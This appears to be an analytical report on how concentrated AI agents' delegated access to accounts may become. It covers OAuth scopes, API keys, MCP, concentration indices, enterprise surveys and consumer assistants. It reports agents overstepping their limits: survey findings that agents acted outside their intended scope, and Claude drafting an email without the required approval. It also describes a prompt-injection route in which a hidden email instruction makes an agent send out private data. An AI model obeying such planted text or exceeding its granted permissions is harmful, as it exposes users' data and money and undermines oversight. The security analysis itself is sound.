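# Forecasting how concentrated AI agents' access to accounts and systems will become

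## What delegated access is and how its concentration is measured

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or calling other software. Delegated access is permission for an agent to read or act in an account or system on behalf of a person or organisation. Individuals give agents access to their email, calendars and payments, while firms give them access to customer records, source code and the production systems that run their services.

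Much of this access may come to run through a few companies. If one of them is hacked or ships a faulty update, everyone who granted access through it is exposed at once, so the size of the worst failures depends partly on how concentrated the access is. Forecasting that concentration requires deciding what counts as access and how to measure its distribution.

In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish four terms that people often use interchangeably. Authority is all the resources someone may reach and all the effects they may produce. A permission is one specific allowed operation. A grant gives part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation or of a wider grant.

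### One invoice, three systems

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent to pay last week's invoice from a printing company. The agent has to find the invoice in the mailbox, check in the accounting system that it is still unpaid, and send the money with a payment tool.

The language model inside the agent does all of this through a surrounding program called the host. The host gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. The model outputs a structured request to run one of them, such as a mailbox search for the printer's name. The host runs the search and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats each request as a proposal that another part of the system still has to authorise.

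Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents it as a replacement for the custom connections that developers had to write for every new data source. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client inside the agent product connects to it. The invoice might involve three servers, one each for mail, accounts and payments. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits in July 2026. That figure counts downloads of code and doesn't show how many accounts agents can enter or what they can do there.

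The owner can limit an app's access to the mailbox fairly precisely. Google divides access to Gmail into scopes, named bundles of permissions that an app requests and the user sees on a consent screen. One scope lets an app view messages and settings, and another lets it send mail. The broadest lets it read and send mail and permanently delete any message, bypassing the trash. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope that will do. Finding an invoice requires only the viewing scope, but that scope covers the whole mailbox, not just the printer's messages.

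Permissions in accounting software can be broader. Intuit's *Learn about scopes*, a guide for developers who connect apps to QuickBooks Online, lists one scope for the main accounting interface and another for payment processing. An agent that needs to look up one bill therefore gets access to all the accounting data. A separate Intuit interface offers a few read-only scopes, such as one for employees' pay types.

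*Treasury for agents*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, lists the permission each tool needs. Sending money requires write permission for outbound payments, and setting up a recipient requires write permission for recipients. By default, the user must review and approve any action that moves live money. The tool list in Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* marks the tools that send, transfer and convert money as needing human confirmation, but not the tool that sets up the recipient. A user who checks the amount but not the recipient's details could approve a payment to an account number from a forged invoice.

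The agent marks the bill as paid and the job is over. The permissions stay until they expire or somebody removes them.

### Five ways in

Agents usually get access to office and consumer software through OAuth. The user signs in at the service itself, sees the requested scopes and agrees. The service's authorisation server then issues a token, a string that the agent's app attaches to each request. The agent never learns the password, the token works only within its scopes, and the user can cancel it without affecting anything else. Many services also issue a refresh token, which the app uses to obtain new access tokens while the user is away. Stripe ends the whole session 14 days after the first authorisation. Tokens generally don't specify the job the agent is meant to do. Surapani and colleagues observe that an ordinary scope for sending email specifies neither the task nor the recipient.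 Ibrahim and Li (2026) add in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents stay fixed after it is issued, even if circumstances change.

An API key is a secret that a developer copies from a service's settings into the agent's configuration. Anyone who holds the key can use it, and the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a thief. Surapani and colleagues rate these keys as coarse in scope and irregularly revoked, because someone has to revoke them by hand. The keys work without anyone present, which suits unattended agents but worries security teams. Stripe recommends a special agent key, with only the permissions the agent needs, for applications that need "independent, persistent access". It gave users until 30 November 2026 to switch, and from December its MCP server rejects full-access keys.

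An agent can also use the user's own account, either by replaying the user's token or by running on the user's computer with whatever credentials the machine already holds. The agent can then do whatever the user can do, and the service's log attributes its actions to the user. According to *AI Identity* (2026), this kind of impersonation and over-broad API keys are what result when developers apply OAuth to agents unmodified. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not rule out this impersonation, because its authorization specification is optional and directs servers that run on the user's machine to take their credentials from the environment instead of using OAuth.

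Larger firms can give the agent its own service identity, as they have long done for other unattended programs. Administrators set its permissions separately from any employee's, its actions appear under its own name, and its credentials can be short-lived. The accounting system can then identify the program making a request, but may not be able to identify the person it is acting for. A clerk who is not allowed to make payments could ask an agent that is allowed to make one, and the payment would go through. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. A single service identity can also act for users across an organisation, through an arrangement called domain-wide delegation. Google reserves one mail-management scope for service accounts that have it.

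Finally, the agent can operate a browser in which the owner has already logged in. OAuth scopes do not limit it there, and it can use any control on the page. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, and the agent opened Gmail freely. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval of every action that a permission policy covered.

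An agent using a borrowed account or a logged-in browser may leave no sign of itself at the service, so a count of tokens, agent keys or MCP connections will miss the least restricted kind of access. Surapani and colleagues describe a related gap inside firms, where unregistered "shadow agents" can call tools.

### Four dimensions of access

A usable description of an agent's access includes which systems it can enter, whether it can act there or only read, how long the permission lasts, and whether a person must approve each use. Saying that an agent "has access to the payment system" provides only the first of these.

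Connecting an agent to more systems increases exposure, but the combination of systems matters more than the number. Model Context Protocol (2026), in a March post on how servers label their tools, discusses what the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can hide an instruction in an email that gets the agent to read confidential data and send it out. The mailbox in the invoice example provides the first two, because it holds private messages and anyone can write to it. A tool that sends messages adds the third. The danger therefore depends on everything connected in one session, and assessing each permission separately will understate it.

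An action tool lets an agent change something outside itself, rather than only read or analyse data. Stripe, for example, has one general tool for reading its data and another for writing. MCP servers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, and a client should assume that an unlabelled tool can make changes, including destructive ones. But these labels are only hints. A dishonest developer can label a tool read-only even though it deletes files, and many servers omit labels altogether, so a count of action tools based on labels depends on what developers chose to declare. Even where a read-only setting exists, people may not use it. About 17% of users reportedly turn on the one offered by GitHub, the software-hosting company.

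Permissions differ in how long they last. A standing permission stays in force until someone removes it, whether or not a task needs it. With just-in-time access, the system issues a permission for a particular action and lets it lapse afterwards. Stripe's 14-day session falls between the two. Whether a user can revoke a permission matters as much as when it expires. Michael and Roesner found that once Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had permission to read or delete files in a folder, the user could not withdraw it within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions stayed in the history and kept it.

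The tools section of the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommends that a human should always be able to deny a tool call, but this is not binding, and products differ. The Claude chatbot offers "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission, yet under "Needs approval" it created an email draft in Michael and Roesner's test without asking. Its stated reason was that it had inferred permission from their request. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also has an automatic reviewer, but as a visible setting that is off by default. A firm's report that humans approve its agents' actions may therefore describe a setting more than what people do.

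The long-standing rule for all four dimensions is least privilege, which means that a user or program should hold only the permissions its task requires. For the invoice, that would mean permission to read one message, check one bill and pay one supplier a set amount once. The scopes that Google and Intuit list would give an agent working on its own far more access than that. Some OAuth extensions can specify the details of a single transaction. Surapani and colleagues consider them helpful but insufficient, because somebody still has to translate a plain-language sentence into limits that a machine can check.

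The rule is also harder to apply to agents because they choose their path as they go. An ordinary program follows a fixed path, so its developer can work out in advance which permissions it needs. An agent might pay the printer through Stripe or through the accounting system's own payment service, and each plan requires different permissions. Zhou and Zhang conclude that the authority an agent needs depends on the plan it selects, which is often incomplete when the user grants access. The easy solution is to grant enough permissions for any plausible plan, but this creates a permissions gap, the difference between what an identity holds and what it uses.

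### Concentrated among whom

Delegated access can be concentrated in two ways. A few users and firms can grant most of it, or most permissions can pass through a few model providers, agent products, MCP servers or identity services.

Access can be highly concentrated among channels but evenly spread among grantors, or the reverse. If a million households each connect one mailbox to the same agent product, access is spread about as evenly as possible among grantors, but all of it runs through one provider. If a bank grants half of all the access in a market and divides it equally among five products, the grants are heavily concentrated but the channels are not. Concentration among grantors matters for a forecast mainly because a few large firms' policies can then change the total, and a survey that counts every firm equally won't capture this. Concentration among channels has more to do with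 correlated failure, which affects many users at once because they depend on the same thing.

The term "provider" is also ambiguous unless the layer is specified. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists the parties to a typical MCP deployment as a user, a host, one or more clients, servers and authorization servers, and the databases or services behind them. The printer's invoice passes through most of these and through a model provider. The agent product or the server may store the tokens, and an attacker who breaks in there could steal them. The model provider may store no tokens, but a change to its model can alter what every agent built on that model does with the tokens it has.

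Shares therefore have to be calculated one layer at a time. If ten agent products each have a tenth of the access but all run on one company's model, access is evenly spread at the product layer while the model layer has a single provider. Adding shares across layers would count the same permission several times, and a company that appears in more than one layer needs a separate tally. This is common. For example, the group revising MCP's tool labels includes Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic, which build both the host programs and the servers.

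Thousands of separate organisations can run MCP servers, so MCP itself is not a provider in this sense. A flaw in a widely used developer kit could still affect many of those servers, so shared code is best treated as another layer, with its shares measured separately.

### Three measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the top-*k* share, the combined share of the *k* largest providers. If three providers account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the access in a layer, the top-1 share is 50% and the top-2 share is 80%. This measure is easy to interpret, but it doesn't show how access is divided among the top *k* providers or among the rest.

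The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) uses every share. It squares each one and adds the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

For the three providers this gives 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The HHI runs from near 0, when there are many small holders, to 1, when one provider carries all the access. Competition authorities often calculate it from percentages instead of fractions, which turns 0.38 into 3,800. The HHI is also the probability that two units of access, picked independently at random, run through the same provider.

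The effective number of providers is 1/HHI, which is the number of equal-sized providers that would give the same HHI. Here it is 1/0.38, or about 2.6. It is below the actual count of three because the largest provider is much bigger than the smallest. In the example of ten equal agent products on one model, the effective number is 10 for products and 1 for models.

Two layers with the same top-1 share can differ a good deal in concentration. If the first provider stays at 50% but the other half is split among ten providers with 5% each, the top-1 share is unchanged, while the HHI falls to 0.275 and the effective number rises to 3.6.

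Published data rarely give every provider's share. If a source reports 50% and 30% for the two leaders and groups the remaining 20% as "other", the HHI must be between 0.34 and 0.38. It is near 0.34 if the remainder is split among many tiny providers, and 0.38 if one provider holds all of it. That gap is tolerable, but it grows with the square of the missing share, so a source that doesn't assign 60% of the market leaves the HHI uncertain by up to 0.36.

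A more serious difficulty is that firms often use several providers, so a survey may find that 70% use one and 60% use another. These figures add up to 130%, so they can't be shares of total access. Dividing each by 1.3 gives 54% and 46%, but these are shares of access only if every firm gives the same amount of access to every provider it uses, and that amount is the same across firms.

### Why counting customers misleads

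Suppose provider A serves 60% of firms, provider B serves the other 40%, and no firm uses both. A's customers let its agents only read documents. B's customers let its agents change the production systems that run their business. A leads when share is measured by customers, and the HHI is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52.

An access-weighted share weights each permission by the harm its misuse could do. If read-only access has a weight of 1 and production access a weight of 5, each provider's share of firms is multiplied by its weight, then divided by the sum of these weighted shares, which is 2.6.

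| | Provider A | Provider B | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms | 60% | 40% | 0.52 |
| Weight | 1 | 5 | |
| Share × weight | 0.6 | 2.0 | |
| Access-weighted share | 23% | 77% | 0.645 |

B has fewer customers but 77% of the weighted access, so a forecast based on customer counts would have focused on the wrong company. Weighting also lowers the effective number of providers from 1.9 to 1.55.

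The weight of 5 is a judgment, and the result depends on it. At a weight of 1.5, the two providers have equal shares and the HHI is 0.50, lower than the customer count suggested. At a weight of 2, B has 57% and the HHI is 0.51. At a weight of 10, B has 87% and the HHI is 0.77. The same usage data can therefore produce anything from an even split to near-dominance, so a weighted figure means little unless the weights and the unweighted figure appear beside it.

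Weights for permissions are easier to defend when they reflect how bad the consequences of failure would be and how hard the action is to undo. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, includes both among the characteristics it uses to describe tasks, calling them criticality and reversibility. Deleting a database or sending an email to an outsider is hard to undo, while drafting the email is not. On that basis, a permission to pay suppliers should weigh more than a permission to prepare payments for someone else to send, and a standing permission that needs no approval should weigh more than one that expires after a single confirmed use.

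Permission to act should not always count for more than permission to read, however. Google puts permission to send mail in its middle tier of sensitivity and permission to read the whole mailbox in its top tier, where apps face stricter checks. Many people would agree with that ranking, given what a mailbox contains. The number of scopes is not a reliable measure either, because Intuit's single accounting scope gives access to far more than two or three of Gmail's narrow scopes do.

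Adding up the weights of individual permissions ignores how those permissions are combined. Three harmless-looking permissions get the same total whether three separate agents hold one each or one agent holds all three, although the lethal trifecta arises only in the second case. Assigning weights to combinations would be more accurate, but an analyst would need to know which permissions each agent holds, and a survey that asks only which products a firm uses doesn't collect that information.

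## How much access firms have given their agents

No public source counts the permissions that firms have granted to AI agents. The closest substitute is surveys that ask security and IT staff about their own organisations. Companies that sell security products paid for most of these surveys. The answers give a rough idea of which systems agents can enter, but a much poorer idea of what agents can do there.

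### The main surveys

Two of the surveys come from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the first (Baron, 2026) and helped write the questions. The Alliance asked which environments agents interact with, whose identity an agent typically uses when it acts, and whether respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. Zenity, which sells security for agents, paid for the second, *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), and helped write its questions. One of its questions was how often agents exceed their intended permissions. The Alliance published the report in April 2026 but had collected the answers the previous autumn.

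The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) ran a survey for Cequence Security, which sells a gateway for controlling agents. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, all respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. EMA asked them whether an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access.

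Illumio, whose software separates parts of a network from one another, asked whether firms now let AI make any decisions or take any actions that a person had to approve a year earlier. Lagonsin (2026) gives the fullest account of the results in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*.

Okta, which sells login and access management, commissioned two surveys. In *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), office workers said whether they had "ever granted an AI tool or AI agent permission to access" various systems, and executives said how widely their organisations use agents. In *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), security chiefs rated statements such as "I know what my agents can connect to".

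| Survey | Respondents | Date | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance (Baron) | 228 IT and security professionals | January 2026 | Aembit |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 445 IT and security professionals | September and November 2025 | Zenity |
| EMA (Cequence Security) | 202 IT and security leaders | Published August 2026 | Cequence Security |
| Illumio (Lagonsin) | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 10 markets | Reported October 2026 | Illumio |
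| Okta, workplace | 492 office workers and 292 executives, 7 countries | March 2026 | Okta |
| Okta, security chiefs | 306 security executives, 6 countries | June 2026 | Okta |

### Access by system

Baron's figures cover the widest range of systems, but an agent that "interacts with" a system may read one file or run the whole system. Netskope (2026), a cloud security company, published figures for write access, which lets an AI tool change data as well as read it. Government Technology's *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) gives the sample as more than 1,200 cybersecurity professionals. The closest figure for customer records comes from a survey by Saviynt, another seller of access management. Çıtak (2026) reports in *Only 16% of enterprises effectively govern AI agent access to core systems* that 71% of organisations use AI tools that access core business systems such as Salesforce,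 which many firms use as their customer database.

| System | Share of organisations | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 40% | Write access (Netskope) |
| Documents | 53% | Write access to collaboration tools (Netskope) |
| Customer records | No separate figure | 71% covers all core business systems (Çıtak) |
| Finance | No usable figure | |
| Code repositories | 25% | Write access (Netskope) |
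| Development pipelines | 35% | Agents interact with them (Baron) |
| Cloud infrastructure | 44% | Agents interact with it (Baron) |
| Identity providers | 8% | Write access (Netskope) |

The email figure covers the access that security staff know about. Okta's worker survey covered the connections that employees make themselves. The text of its report lists email, cloud storage, collaboration tools and customer databases among the systems they have opened to AI, without giving percentages for each. It reports that 16% of workers had given an AI tool login credentials or passwords in the previous six months. A count of tokens will also miss access given by pasting a password into a chat window.

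On customer records, EMA's results add only that about a quarter of firms use agents in customer support, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*. These agents can presumably look up customers, but it is unknown whether they can also edit customer records or issue refunds.

The lack of a figure for finance is the most serious gap, because payments are hard to undo. Some accounting software probably falls under "internal applications", which agents interact with at 56% of Baron's organisations, and some under Saviynt's core business systems, but neither category can be split to give a figure for finance.

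The figures for code look inconsistent. Half of Baron's respondents have agents that write code or assist developers, but only a quarter of Netskope's respondents say their agents have write access to repositories. The samples differ, and respondents may also count access differently. A coding agent on a developer's own machine often uses the developer's credentials, so a security officer may not count it as having its own access.

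Estimates are lower for more powerful kinds of access. Check Point (2026), a security company, reports that 64% of organisations have agents in pilot or production, and that 12%, or about one in five of those with agents, have given them privileged access to core systems. Netskope's figure for identity providers is lower still, at 8%, but these services control which accounts can enter a firm's other systems, so an agent that can change them may be able to open everything behind them. If write access to an identity provider is weighted five times as heavily as write access to email, the 8% counts for as much as the 40%. An access-weighted forecast therefore depends heavily on small percentages, which surveys of a few hundred people measure badly.

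None of these figures is broken down by provider, but the Zenity-sponsored survey did count how many agent platforms each organisation uses. It found that 5% use a single platform, 44% use two or three, and 43% use four or more. At least 87% would therefore appear on more than one company's customer list.

### How much agents may do without asking

In Illumio's survey, 70% said that they let AI do things that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. A firm could say yes after a single such change, so one whose agent now closes duplicate help-desk tickets counts the same as one whose agent pays suppliers. The figure doesn't measure how many approvals firms have dropped, or for which tasks.

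Firms appear more cautious in surveys about overall practice. In a poll by ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors and security staff, 36% said that humans approve most AI-generated actions beforehand, 26% said that humans review selected decisions afterwards, and 20% did not know (*AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape*). PPC Land's *Agentic AI is already in production, most teams just won't say it* cites a survey in which 38.1% of teams require approval for every agent action, 52.6% require it for some, and only 4% require none. These results are compatible with Illumio's, since a team that requires approval for some actions may well have dropped an approval during the past year.

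Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that about three in ten of Illumio's respondents would let an agent change production systems with nobody checking. In Lagonsin's breakdown, 32% are comfortable with AI running security investigations without human review, 29% with unsupervised code changes, and 26% with AI granting or revoking access permissions. The last matters most because such an agent could widen its own access or another agent's.

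Illumio also reports that, among the 56% of respondents who accept more cyber risk than a year ago, 47% actually permit autonomous actions in production. Those who permit them make up 26% of the whole sample (0.56 × 0.47), and the true share is higher if any of the other respondents do too. The figure is lower for fixing security problems, which 14% of security professionals let AI do with no human involved, according to an article from the Cloud Security Alliance.

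Of EMA's 202 respondents, 94% said they were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, while 33% said that new agents receive only the access their task requires. At least 61% must therefore be confident without applying least privilege to new agents. These answers can be consistent, since a firm can grant broad access and believe that its agents need all of it. But TechInformed reports that 38% give broad standing access and review it periodically, and they would not learn much about what each task requires from a periodic review.

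Baron's respondents seem to hold the opposite view, with 74% agreeing that agents often receive more access than necessary. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. EMA asked people to rate their own firm's agents, in effect their own work. The Alliance asked whether they agreed with a general statement about agents, and the 74% includes 53% who only "somewhat" agreed.

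The surveys also differ on how many organisations let agents use shared credentials or a person's identity. Baron reports that 43% run agents under shared service accounts and 31% under a human user's identity, with more than one answer allowed. In EMA's survey, only 3% said that agents share or inherit credentials (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). Of the security chiefs Okta surveyed, 21% govern agents through shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions. EMA's question was mainly about policy, and 32% of its respondents require a unique identity for each agent but don't consistently enforce it, so many firms could truthfully report such a policy in one survey and shared accounts in the other.

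A third of Baron's respondents did not know how often their agents' credentials change. Another 30% said monthly or less often, rarely, or never, and 20% said continuously or with every use. These figures are weak evidence of how long agents keep their permissions, because replacing a credential limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy but leaves the permission itself in place.

### The 65% whose agents overstepped

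EMA's most quoted finding is that agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of organisations. EMA also found that 29% reported a measurable impact and 36% a near miss. TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* presents the 29% as a share of the 65%. On that reading, only 19% of all organisations, or about 38 of the 202, had suffered an impact.

The full set of answers rules this out. TechInformed reports that 29% of organisations had an impact, 36% had a near miss, just over a third knew of no out-of-scope action, and 1% were unsure. These add up to 100% of the sample, and the first two make up the 65%. *Agents Without Guardrails* (Dasher, 2026), by the sponsor's marketing chief, also says that 29% had an impact and "another 36%" a near miss. So about 59 organisations reported an impact and about 72 a near miss.

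The answer option covered data exposure as well as financial, operational and reputational consequences. EMA does not break these impacts down by type or severity, so a brief outage and a large theft would count equally.

A second EMA figure is a share of respondents, but Cequence Security's release reports it as a share of pilots, saying that 31% of agent pilots "have been paused indefinitely, discontinued, or abandoned". According to TechInformed, EMA asked what had happened to most of the pilots that did not reach production, and 19% of respondents said they had paused them while 12% said they had discontinued them. The 33% for least privilege is also a share of organisations, not agents.

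### Comparing answers with records

Respondents can report only what they know about their agents, and many lack a full record of what those agents do. In Illumio's survey, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. EMA found that 46% could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's actions over the past 30 days. In November, *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered a similar result from the security company Palo Alto Networks. Across these three results, which have different sponsors and wordings, between 40% and 51% of organisations lacked a full record. Their agreement makes this one of the more reliable findings in this literature, but it also weakens the other findings, because nearly half the respondents may have been guessing about what their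 agents do.

Confidence also varies with seniority. In March, 90% of the executives Okta surveyed were confident that they could see which AI tools their organisation uses. In June, 47% of the security chiefs it surveyed were confident that they could identify every agent. Okta's two questions differed, but Heimdal (2026), a security company, asked 1,000 IT professionals at different levels the same question. In the United States, 29% of top executives said that their organisation had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of the mid-level staff who manage that risk. In Britain the gap was smaller, 18% to 11%.

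Records of how agents are configured avoid some of these problems. Opsin (2026), which sells governance of workplace AI tools, analysed production environments in eight industries between March 2025 and June 2026. Among agents that someone had provisioned beyond the default settings, 60% had allow-all access instead of permissions limited to their task.

The finding covers only agents that go beyond the default settings. If one agent in five does, it applies to 12% of all agents; if four in five do, it applies to 48%. Opsin's announcement gives neither that proportion nor the number of firms and agents in the analysis, yet its headline describes 60% of enterprise agents as "over-permissioned". That may be based on a separate finding that 60% of agents had capabilities beyond their original stated intent, but Opsin had to judge what that intent was. Its count of one agent per employee also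 includes drafts, some of which may never run.

Opsin's 60% is a share of agents, whereas EMA's two-thirds is the share of firms that do not apply least privilege, so the similar figures do not mean that Opsin's records confirm EMA's survey. One firm with a thousand carelessly configured agents could dominate Opsin's figure but would count once in EMA's. Together, the two results support the weaker claim that broad grants are common.

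Other records measure how far agents have spread. The code-security company Snyk scanned about 1.39 million code repositories belonging to 3,044 customer accounts and found evidence of agent components in 1,004 of them, or 33%, according to Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026). In Baron's survey, only 18% said they used no agents. Both figures can be right, because a scan of a firm's code misses agents that the firm buys ready-made. Token Security, which sells agent security, reports in *The Agentic Pulse* that users had connected 49.8% of the chatbots it examined to company systems. That figure is a share of chatbots, so it can't be compared with the other two.

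None of these datasets shows what each agent could change and whether it ever did. Such a record does exist for employees' permissions. Security Buzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance* reports that a study by the companies Oso and Cyera covers 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers.

### Why the surveys do not form a trend

Forecasters can't reliably extend a trend from these figures, as the Cloud Security Alliance's own surveys show. In its Zenity-sponsored survey from autumn 2025, 47% of organisations had had a security incident involving an agent. In January 2026 it surveyed 418 people for Token Security, and the share with incidents was 65%, according to TechIntelPro's *Cloud Security Alliance Survey*. The 18-point difference over about three months is not reliable evidence of a rise, because the respondents were different and each sponsor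 had helped write its own questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance also ran a survey for the identity company Strata in autumn 2025, with 285 responses.

The share of firms that "have agents" is just as slippery. Reports from 2026 contain all of these figures:

- 51% have agents in live production, in a survey of 740 business and technology leaders for ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026), which puts the number under the heading of an adoption "misconception".
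- 64% have agents in pilot or production, in Check Point's report.
- 82% have agents of some kind, in Baron's survey.
- 92% of executives report moderate or widespread use, in Okta's workplace survey.

Okta's question gave Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot as examples of autonomous agents, so a firm that had bought a writing or coding assistant could easily say yes. A different report, Auth0's *Okta’s Businesses at Work 2026 Report* (2026), describes 82% of businesses as having limited to moderate adoption, whereas 58% of the executives chose "widespread". Answers within a single survey can also be hard to reconcile. In Baron's, 18% of respondents use no agents at all, but only 15% say that agents are not used in production.

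Even if everyone agreed on a definition, the share of firms that have agents would be a poor measure of growth, because a firm counts the same whether it has one agent or a thousand. As adoption nears 100%, that share can barely rise, but the number of agents and their access can keep growing.

Small samples make survey results less precise. If Baron's 228 respondents were a random sample, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. The margin would be about 7 points for EMA's 202 respondents and about 3 for Illumio's 1,100. These margins don't account for the larger problem that people who agree to answer a survey about agent security may differ from those who don't. EMA's survey and Okta's survey of workers also excluded people with no involvement in AI, so their results can't describe firms in general.

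The sponsors may also bias the results, since nearly all of them sell a remedy for the problem that their survey measures. Any bias is more likely to come from which questions they ask and how they describe the results than from invented answers, of which there is no sign. In the Zenity-sponsored survey, for example, 53% said that agents exceed their permissions "occasionally or sometimes", but the summary describes such violations as "routine rather than exceptional". Respondents have the opposite incentive, to make their own controls look good, as EMA's 94% suggests. These two biases may not cancel out, and the published results don't show which is larger.

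PYMNTS (2026), a publisher of payments research, comes closest to providing a repeated measurement. In August 2025, nearly all the firms it surveyed refused to give agents any meaningful authority. By November, nearly 40% of product leaders were willing to allow some autonomous access. This may reflect a real shift, and Illumio's 70% figure also suggests one. However, the comparison is between firms and product leaders, and both figures measure willingness to grant access rather than access actually granted. The size of the change is therefore too uncertain to use as a growth rate.

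### What a good repeated survey would ask

A useful survey would put the same questions to the same firms every six months or so. It would define an agent by what it can do, with examples of products that count and products that don't, and would ask how many agents the firm runs. Then it would go through the systems one by one, including the accounting and payment systems that current surveys leave out. For each system, firms would report:

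- whether any agent can read it, change it, or administer other people's access to it;
- when that permission expires, if it does;
- what share of last month's actions a person approved beforehand;
- which agent product, model provider and connecting tool the access runs through.

The last item matters most for forecasting concentration, but none of the main surveys reports it. Payment data can show which AI companies a firm buys from, but not which of them can access its payroll system.

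Asking about last month's actions would also avoid the trouble with "comfortable", because whether a firm let an agent change production without approval in October is a matter of fact. The survey should offer "don't know" as an answer and report it separately, since a fall in the share of respondents choosing it could otherwise look like a change in access.

The researchers should check the answers from part of the sample against records. A firm could export a list of the tokens, keys and service accounts its agents use, and the researchers could compare it with the security chief's answers. Agent makers also hold useful records, such as Anthropic's data on approvals in its coding agent, Claude Code. If the gap between answers and records proved stable, the researchers could use it to correct the answers from the rest of the sample.

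The sample would need to be larger than most of those above. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point change from around 50%, two separate random samples would need about 1,570 firms each. Surveying the same firms again would reduce that number, because each firm's earlier answer would serve as its baseline. The survey should oversample large firms, because they grant so much of the access, and analysts should report results both per firm and weighted by access. It would also help to have a funder with nothing to sell and to publish the full questionnaire with the number of people behind each percentage. Publishing those details would have prevented the confusion over EMA's 29%.

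## Access to personal email, bank accounts and payments

Individuals mostly grant access through the settings of a few consumer assistants. The companies that make these assistants document what each one can connect to and when it should ask for confirmation, but they publish much less about how many people have connected anything. The table is current as of late 2026, except for the Claude entry, which comes from Michael and Roesner's tests in May and June, and the Comet entry, which comes from an index of agents on the market in 2025.

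| Assistant and system | Read or act | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, mail, calendar and files | Both | User's choice, from every use to none |
| ChatGPT, bank accounts | Read only | No actions to confirm |
| ChatGPT, trades through plugins | Act | Every trade, on the provider's own screen |
| Gemini, mail, calendar and files | Both | Before sending messages or changing data |
| Gemini, shopping | Act | Before the final "Buy" |
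| Gemini in Chrome, signed-in websites | Both | User takes over to complete payments |
| Claude, connected apps | Both | Set for each permission |
| Perplexity's Comet, signed-in websites | Both | None once a task has started |

### Mail, calendars and files

OpenAI added connectors for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts to ChatGPT alongside GPT-5 in August 2025. BetaNews' *ChatGPT now integrates with Gmail, Google Calendar and Contacts* reported that they let the chatbot refer to a user's messages and appointments. ChatGPT can now also make changes in connected services, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*.

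OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four permission settings. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT needs approval even to read. "Allow read actions" lets it read without approval but not make changes, and "Allow low-risk actions" also lets it make minor changes. "Allow all actions" lets it do anything the app supports without asking. This last setting isn't in the account-wide menu but may be available for individual apps. OpenAI gives sending an email, deleting a file and making a purchase as examples of actions that may need extra review.

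These settings control when ChatGPT asks for approval, but don't change what its token allows. For Gmail, OpenAI requests a scope called gmail.modify, which allows everything except permanent deletion, including reading, drafting and sending mail. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting advice, users who connect Google apps must approve every permission requested for the apps they select, so someone who only wants summaries of their mail also grants permission to send it. An intruder who stole the token could do the same damage whether the user had chosen "Always ask" or "Allow all actions".

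Users have been able to connect several Google accounts within one ChatGPT conversation since 28 August 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included*. The same conversation can therefore have access to a work inbox with confidential messages and a personal inbox that any stranger can write to. OpenAI also lets eligible users create tasks that run whenever a new Gmail message arrives, so an outsider may be able to start the agent by sending an email. The task pauses if an action needs approval, but how often that happens depends on the setting the user chose.

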